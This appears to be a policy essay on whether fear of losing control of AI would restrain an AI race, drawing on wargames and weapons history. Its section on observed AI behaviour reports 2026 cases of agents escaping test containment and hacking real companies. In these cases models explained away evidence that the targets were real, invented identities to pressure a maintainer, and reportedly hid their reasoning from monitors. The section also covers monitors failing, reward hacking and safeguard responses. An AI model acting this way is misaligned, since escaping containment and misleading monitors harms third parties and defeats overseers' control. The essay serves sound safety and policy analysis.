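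In Robot Insurgency, players who had considered confronting China wanted its help once they learned that an uncontrolled AI was responsible. A committed supporter of racing could change plans in the same way after learning this, without changing their view of how likely an uncontrolled AI is. In Two Moonshots, the players' priorities largely explained their recommendations, and the players might have recommended the same things before the exercise.

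Players of Robot Insurgency did not ask for limits on building AI in the lists of capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues compiled, despite the vivid danger in the game. In every run, some players wanted a plan for developing AI defenses rapidly because they expected to need AI to fight AI. The questions were mostly about managing a crisis, so the absence of limits is weak evidence that players opposed them. But a frightening scenario can evidently increase demand for more capable AI as well as for caution.

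A proper test of whether a game has a lasting effect on officials' views would ask them how much risk they would accept to win, before the game and again several months afterward. A comparison group could read the same briefing without playing. RAND's notetakers recorded what players said during the sessions. Their notes help identify gaps in a government's plans, but cannot distinguish a lasting change in players' views from playing along for two hours.

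## Historical cases of weapons that endangered their users

Governments have owned weapons that could harm the side using them. Poison gas can drift back over the troops who released it, a disease can spread to the attacker's own population, and a nuclear war could ruin the climate of the country that started it. If states gave up such weapons because of the danger to themselves, a government that feared losing control of a superintelligence might hold back too. Strategists call this kind of restraint self-deterrence. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, published by the US Army War College, recommends studying an opponent's fears even if one cannot cause what it fears.

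### Poison gas and its drawbacks

The chlorine Germany released at Ypres in April 1915 opened a wide gap in the Allied line. Gas rarely worked as well again, because armies soon issued masks. It also depended on the weather, and at Loos that September the wind carried British chlorine back over British trenches. Gas caused only about 1 percent of military deaths in the war. An army that used it had to haul extra equipment, fight in masks and expect gas attacks in return.

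The simplest explanation for why Britain, Germany and the United States did not use gas in battle in the Second World War is therefore that it wasn't worth the trouble. *B* was small in the formula for military utility, so even a modest danger to the user was enough to rule gas out.

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald reject this explanation because armed forces often judged gas useful. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) quotes British officials who concluded from trials in December 1939 that they had "a potential weapon of great value". Hermann Ochsner, who ran Germany's chemical warfare program, thought that a surprise attacker would have the advantage even over an equally well-prepared defender.

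Price and Tannenwald's best example is the Pacific war. The United States did not use gas there, although it would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat that Japan would have retaliated. Legro points out that the Allies accepted burning the same soldiers alive with flamethrowers. But "no threat" seems too strong for the earlier part of the war. In 1942 the British Army had good evidence that Japan was using gas in China, and chose to ignore it partly because a British response might have brought gas attacks on India.

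Fear of retaliation clearly mattered in Europe, but it doesn't fully explain why Britain and Germany didn't use gas against each other in the Second World War. Both could also retaliate against bombing, yet they bombed each other's cities on a huge scale.

### The taboo and military culture

Price attributes the difference to a moral taboo that owed much to luck. In 1899 the Hague Conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain sought tariffs and funding by exaggerating the power of gas, which frightened people into supporting a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed one through against the advice of an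 expert subcommittee, which wanted to treat gas like any other weapon. The resulting treaty never took effect, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using chemical weapons in war.

The fear behind the gas ban was out of proportion to the weapon. According to Price and Tannenwald, gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. Fear of a weapon can evidently support restraint even when specialists think the danger is exaggerated.

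Legro instead examines the internal workings of the armed forces. He compares three kinds of warfare that governments condemned between the world wars and wanted to limit in 1939.

| Kind of warfare | Attitude of the armed forces | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | The German navy considered them central to its work | Germany escalated |
| Bombing of cities | Britain's air force believed that bombing could win a war | Britain escalated after a German raid on London that was probably an accident |
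| Poison gas | Neither country's forces wanted it | Both held back |

Many incidents could have triggered gas warfare in the Second World War but did not. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news and did not use the incident as an excuse to retaliate. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

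Legro's explanation overlaps with the simpler one about how useful gas was. German officers disliked gas because it slowed fast-moving attacks and clogged supply lines, and British officers disliked it because it complicated the battlefield. These drawbacks affected the user, but they were closer to a nuisance than a danger. His evidence is also better at explaining why accidents did not lead to gas warfare than why no government deliberately started it.

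*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyzes a survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii in 1944. Up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 67 percent who would have used them only in retaliation and 24 percent who would have used them first. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less supportive, perhaps because the experience made them sympathize with the victims or fear facing gas themselves.

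I think all three explanations are partly right. Gas was useful enough to tempt armies, but rarely enough to overcome the taboo, professional officers' dislike of it and the fear of retaliation together.

### Use against people without protection

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The victims generally had little protective equipment and little or no ability to retaliate with chemical weapons, so the attackers were in much less danger than Britain or Germany would have been.

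Price and Tannenwald explain the pattern differently. They argue that the taboo was part of how European states defined themselves as civilized, and that it gave less protection to people they considered uncivilized. Italy defended its conduct by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. But the people whom colonial powers looked down on were usually also the people without masks, so it is hard to tell from these cases whether prejudice or calculation led to the use of gas. The Pacific war is better evidence for a taboo because the United States did not use gas, even though many Americans despised the Japanese and gas would have worked.

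*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the Ghouta attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides in Syria denied using them and governments and the public were outraged. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators agreed, even though Western governments never carried out the military strikes they had discussed. The taboo did not prevent the attack, though it had enough force to make a government lie about it.

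### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest parallel to the feared loss of control of AI, because a germ can multiply and spread after its release. President Richard Nixon renounced them completely on November 25, 1969, saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He renounced only the first use of chemical weapons.

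The review behind the decision was about more than whether the weapon could be controlled. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for it that spring. According to a staff summary for the National Security Council, the country had no coherent policy on chemical and biological weapons and needed one to guide both military doctrine and arms control talks. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the documents, also shows diplomatic pressure. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban to the UN General Assembly, and the American ambassador there warned that his delegation would be in trouble without a settled position.

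The United States could also easily give up biological weapons. Victims take days to fall ill, so germs make poor battlefield weapons, and nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would respond with nuclear weapons. With its large nuclear arsenal, the United States also had good reason not to help poorer countries get weapons of mass destruction, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to officials that American research would show those countries how to make a cheap one.

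The weapons seem to have been a technical success. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, describes the program as succeeding after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. The main lethal germs in the stockpile, such as anthrax, do not spread easily between people, so a global epidemic was more a danger of biological warfare in general than of the weapons Nixon was about to destroy.

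Laird had wanted officials to stop discussing chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ordered them to treat the two separately. Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept chemical weapons, whose effects a commander could better predict, which suggests that fear of uncontrollable effects had some influence. But the United States gave up very little by doing so, so the decision is a poor test of whether the same fear would outweigh a large advantage.

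### The Soviet program after the ban

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a new network of supposedly civilian institutes. Soviet scientists studied smallpox and plague, which spread between people and were therefore harder to control than most of the agents Nixon had given up. As New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts, President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the Soviet program had continued throughout it.

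Soviet officials had direct evidence of the danger to their own people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons program. Some officials suspected that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick, and new genetic engineering methods seemed likely to produce better ones.

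One superpower's judgment that a weapon was not worth having thus did not constrain the other. The United States could tolerate this because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack. A government that stopped work on superintelligence would have no such fallback if its rival's system could overcome nuclear deterrence, which is what supporters of a race fear.

### Igniting the atmosphere

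In 1942, early in the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread and ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced leading physicists that this would not happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they expected, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But only a bomb far bigger than any then under consideration could heat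 the air that much, and another kind of energy loss, not included in that figure, would widen the margin. They still thought the lack of good experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

It is reassuring that the physicists investigated the risk of ignition despite their hurry. But their findings were favorable, so nobody had to choose between safety and the bomb. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, would have stopped if the risk had been above about three in a million. Bethe later objected that the physicists had found ignition impossible, so there was no such probability to consider. If Compton did set that limit, it was very strict. Even the skeptical superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI, 0.12 percent by 2100, is about 400 times higher.

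In 1954 American physicists underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. They expected about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout hit Marshall Islanders, Japanese fishermen and American servicemen.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly out of alarm that radioactive fallout was turning up in their own citizens' food. They moved the tests underground and went on developing new weapons.

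### Nuclear winter

In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". If so, an attacker might suffer a catastrophe even if its victim did not retaliate.

Leaders heard about the research on nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview and compared it with the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1810s. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the findings had been a great stimulus to act. It is much harder to show that the research changed what they did. Gorbachev was speaking long after the events, and a failing economy and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also pushed him toward disarmament. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including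 missile defense. By 1986 newer climate models were predicting milder effects, which gave skeptics another reason to dismiss the warning.

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles but left tens of thousands of warheads, far more than Turco and Sagan's group thought were needed to cause a nuclear winter. The two leaders would probably have cut many more if their main motive had been fear of harming their own countries. The nuclear winter research may have made both men more willing to negotiate, but it probably did not determine what they agreed to.

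### Why shared fear may not produce an agreement

Two governments that both want to give up a weapon may not find a safe way to verify that the other has done so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem as two limits on inspections. They must catch enough cheating to deter it, but not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement.

Suppose inspectors need a 60 percent chance of catching a violation to deter it. If any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance would reveal too much, no agreement is possible. If a better design raises that limit to 70 percent, both sides can accept inspections with a 60 to 70 percent chance. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal no useful secrets, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating would be. Perfect monitoring would then leave neither side weaker than it would be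 without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because they took years to build and were easy to see under construction. They failed to limit air forces because civilian aircraft factories could soon make bombers. An agreement would have needed intrusive inspections, which Britain feared would expose how few supplies its forces had. The missile treaty of 1987 succeeded after negotiators dropped a proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and settled on narrower ones. These used a sensor at a missile factory to recognize banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others.

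Gorbachev's rise to power also helped. This fits Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and Soviet scientists could hide their weapons work in buildings that resembled ordinary laboratories. AI is more like aircraft or germs than battleships in being hard to inspect, because the same data center can serve civilian and military purposes and may hold secrets of both kinds.

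### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Countries could give up chemical and biological weapons and still keep their chemical industries and hospitals. AI has enormous civilian value, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the interwar powers, which could have made mechanized armies easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this might have done too much economic damage. A ban on superintelligence could be much narrower, though it would probably restrict some chips and research that companies want for other purposes.

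The danger from AI is also harder to demonstrate than the danger from poison gas. An army can release gas on a test range and measure where it goes, and the generals of 1939 remembered its use in the First World War. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, and a president who hears conflicting estimates of the risk can choose whichever is most convenient.

The expected payoff from superintelligence is also far higher than from gas. In the formula for military utility, if the benefit is a hundred times larger and the harm stays the same, a 9 percent limit on acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. But a superintelligence could also cause much greater harm than gas, and if the harm is a hundred times larger too, the limit returns to 9 percent. A leader may still find it easier to imagine victory than an unprecedented disaster.

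Moral revulsion is unlikely to make up the difference. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks that varied in weapon, expected civilian casualties and chance of success. With the other details held constant, respondents liked cyberattacks best and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons least. A data center full of AI agents probably seems more like a cyberattack than like a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

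A government that expected a superintelligence project to destroy its own country if it went wrong might show more restraint than these cases suggest. No state has had a weapon that its leaders saw this way. Soldiers can wear masks, governments can vaccinate people against some diseases, and the accidents at Bari and Sverdlovsk killed a small part of each city's population.

### Danger as a cause of restraint

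States have responded to danger from their own weapons most readily when they had a substitute. The British air force preferred explosives to gas, Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and the nuclear powers could test underground. The obvious substitute for superintelligence is weaker AI systems that people can control and that still provide much of the economic and military benefit. An adviser who wants to persuade a government to stop short of superintelligence will probably have more success by showing what those systems can do than by relying on fear alone.

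The nuclear powers that signed the atmospheric test ban kept testing weapons underground, where the tests released less fallout. A government that becomes frightened of its own AI program may likewise add guards, better containment and more testing, and then continue the program.

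## Observed AI behavior and what it says about control

People can also learn about control by watching what current AI models do when a task goes wrong. In 2026 several companies found that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. These cases are some of the best public evidence about *p*, the chance of losing control, although the models were far from superintelligent.

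### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its restricted environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and reported on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems in three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

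In the tests, a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the situation as a simulation.

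In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In September Anthropic revised that account in an alignment assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

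Anthropic therefore diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The reruns also made the research model look worse, since it continued the attack in most of them. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden evidence, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

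Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had also entered real companies' systems.

### Bad containment or bad behavior

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that OpenAI's case was mainly a failure of containment and that ordinary security measures still decide the outcome. Some analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* were more dismissive. They pointed out that the models would not have hacked anything without prompting, and one doubted that the models were escaping on their own.

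Poor containment cannot fully explain the unauthorized actions. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving harmful code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm from this.

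None of these incidents was a loss of control in the sense used for the racing dilemma, because people could have stopped the models at any time, though they often didn't know there was anything to stop. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January but wasn't discovered until August, and two of the affected companies learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.

Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring to a defense ministry, because a military cyber unit would give Claude that instruction and would probably remove the same safeguards.

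### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents and tested eight models in them. In the hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In the other simulation, a model could finish an ordinary technical job only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its environment |
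|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasizes, but in the hacking exercise both took severely harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6. Attempts to leave the environment fell more steadily.

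An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behavior in these tests, and the surroundings that models identified as fake were in fact fake, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in use. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is not a useful rate either, because few of those runs are likely to have combined an open connection with a task that the model could not solve honestly. The evidence supports the claim that capable models sometimes behave this way under pressure, but it gives little basis for estimating how often.

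Anthropic could not find a single cause but suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. None of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38 percent of runs. If this explanation is right, a race would make the problem worse, because developers would have less time to find and remove the training tasks that reward cheating.

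Monitoring results were mixed. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. An older monitor, an AI model that reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. With the reasoning included, the monitor had also accepted the argument that everything was simulated.

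This makes it risky to assume safeguards are independent. Two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will both fail only 1 percent of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10 percent if the same argument defeats both.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

For two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the company's largest planned run remained on hold and that it had expanded its automated monitoring. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers,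 and developers in a close race would be tempted to avoid that extra computation.

In another escape, on September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged the incident less severe than earlier ones. It abandoned the training run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

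The quick alarm is good evidence that monitoring can work. By comparison, Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The model's training had also penalized escapes of this kind without eliminating them.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI ended internet access during the training of its frontier models in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitors now automatically stop a training job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an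 order.

A 35-second halt would have helped on September 20. It would do less against a superintelligence that had already copied itself to someone else's computers, or that behaved well until a halt could no longer stop it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. The company calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. A government could not currently get a nuclear-style safety case for a frontier model before connecting it to its weapons.

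### What employees say about unreleased models

The public incidents mostly involve models weaker than the companies' best internal ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described those models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

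The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy human monitors. This would be worse than anything in Anthropic's four incidents, where the models did not conceal what they had done. It would also weaken one of the main methods for catching bad behavior, which is reading the models' reasoning.

Two dozen sources are a better basis than the "handful" of researchers in Gladstone's 2023 poll, but Mills had to rely on people willing to talk to a reporter and does not say what share of staff agrees with them. The companies' replies make the account more believable, since neither denied it in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

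Anthropic's comment also applies to a secret national program, which would keep its superintelligence internal by design.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

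The estimate is less certain than the headlines suggested. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It also comes from benchmarks, which may not predict performance on messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgment. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

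Even so, the direction is worrying. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The result surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

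Forecast timelines have shortened accordingly. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. On November 10 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

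These forecasts do not independently confirm METR's finding. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data, and the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. If Anthropic is unusual, or benchmarks overstate its progress, all three could be wrong.

### Less time for oversight and diplomacy

The faster pace is already making outside oversight harder. At twice the earlier rate of progress, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered what would previously have taken about five months, so its findings started to go out of date before anyone could publish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly available models are also becoming harder to measure.

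AI can also help with safety research, but it is unclear whether that work is speeding up as much as capability research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. There is reason to expect capability research to benefit more, because AI currently improves fastest on tasks with clear answers, and determining whether a model behaves as intended when unobserved is not such a task.

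Diplomacy does not speed up in the same way. If two governments need 18 months to negotiate limits and inspections, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in three years at METR's central estimate, or in four and a half years at the top of the range. The negotiators would be agreeing on rules for systems much weaker than the ones in use when the agreement took effect. A government that wants the option of a treaty therefore has to start negotiating while the danger still looks uncertain.

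Faster progress also makes Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead harder to apply. A six-month lead would cover more progress than before, but people would still have only six months to notice a problem, argue about it and persuade a president to stop.

### Alignment methods that worked

Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 at the end. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely during training, so the improvement probably came from broader changes rather than from training aimed at the test.

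*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, gives a clearer example. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own rate of misbehavior on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved its score, but did not help in separate audits. The result suggests that good behavior can carry over to unfamiliar situations when a model learns something more general than the right answers. But the experiments used older Claude models, and a near-zero rate on one test does not guarantee good behavior from a stronger model that can recognize tests.

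METR's judgment of the present danger is also reassuring. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, though it found the company's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

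Existing methods can therefore make models behave better, and evaluators with inside access to the company do not think its summer models were about to cause a catastrophe. Both points are consistent with the view of a researcher quoted by Fortune, who said that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them. Such methods are very useful when people can switch a system off and retrain it, but a state that built a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

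### From these incidents to superintelligence

The International AI Safety Report gives three conditions for severe loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. The incidents provide some evidence of propensity and show how easily an ordinary mistake can create an opportunity. They provide little evidence that the models had the capability to defeat oversight, because people could stop every one of them once they knew what it was doing.

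The incidents support a high *p* only if two assumptions hold. The first is that recklessness will persist in much more capable systems. The record on this is mixed, since Mythos 5 was worse than the models before it but its successors were better. The second is that recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task is dangerous enough without any hidden goals. Those worried about loss of control seem to have the better argument on this point, because a system that explains away evidence to finish its task could also explain away an instruction to stop. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clear limits still had some effect.

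A calculation shows how much the incidents might change an adviser's estimate of *p*. Suppose the adviser initially thinks there is a 75 percent chance that *p* is 5 percent and a 25 percent chance that it is 20 percent, for an average of 8.75 percent. If the incidents are twice as likely when *p* is 20 percent, the probability of that higher value rises to 40 percent and the average to 11 percent. This modest change is enough to cross the 10 percent threshold at which racing alone stops being worthwhile in the two-state game. An adviser who was initially certain that *p* was 5 percent would not change the estimate.

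The incidents happened too late to be included in Gladstone's 2024 assessment or the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Rendall and colleagues cited investigations of rule-breaking agents in their case against a race. Harris and colleagues had to rely on what frightened employees told them. A future government assessment could examine what the models did, since Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and METR has agreed to investigate all four of the company's incidents.

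## What strategists and governments say and do

A strategist can take loss of control seriously and still want to race. Aschenbrenner does, while Katzke and Futerman start from the same danger and want both sides to hold back. Counting how often people bring up the danger therefore reveals little about whether they think a race defeats itself. It is more useful to separate four steps that a strategist or government might take:

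1. mention loss of control as a danger
2. rank it against the danger of a rival's victory
3. conclude that racing is self-defeating
4. change policy for that reason

It is easier to mention the danger of losing control of superintelligence than to rank it against the danger of falling behind a rival, because ranking them means saying what a country should give up when the two conflict. Some strategists may conclude only that everybody loses if everybody races, which is compatible with racing until there is an agreement. Acting on the danger through policy is mainly up to governments, and a policy change counts only if it limits the government's own side, which excludes export controls that slow down a rival.

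### Writers and institutions

The idea that an AI race could hurt its participants reached mainstream strategists well before the current AI boom. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind, because it could push every country into fielding unsafe systems. Racing would then be self-defeating for the countries as a group. However, Scharre was writing about military AI that fails in use, and a country can recover from such failures.

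Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, weeks before Kissinger died. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control and urged the United States and China to start talks on limiting AI. They thought the risk of catastrophe was serious enough to justify negotiating with the main rival, but did not ask the United States to give up its lead. About a year later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Kissinger had helped inspire, was advising Trump to get AGI first.

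Eric Schmidt, who chairs that project, then cowrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a crash program. This is probably the clearest example of a prominent strategist accepting a version of the claim. However, the paper's argument rests mainly on how China would react, and a reader who expects good security to deal with that need not accept the rest.

As Clark summarizes it, RAND's strategy of September 2026 aims to secure American advantage and also "ensure humanity's survival with agency". The United States would pay for AI safety research, tools to observe AI development at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. RAND calls this "Freedom of Action". The approach is sensible while nobody knows how hard AI will be to control, and it would make it more practical to stop development later. But it postpones the choice between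 advantage and survival, and a president might have to make that choice quickly.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has gone less far in its recent work on frontier AI. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has fought state regulation. That position is about how to regulate companies, and someone who wants to race to build advanced AI could also hold it.

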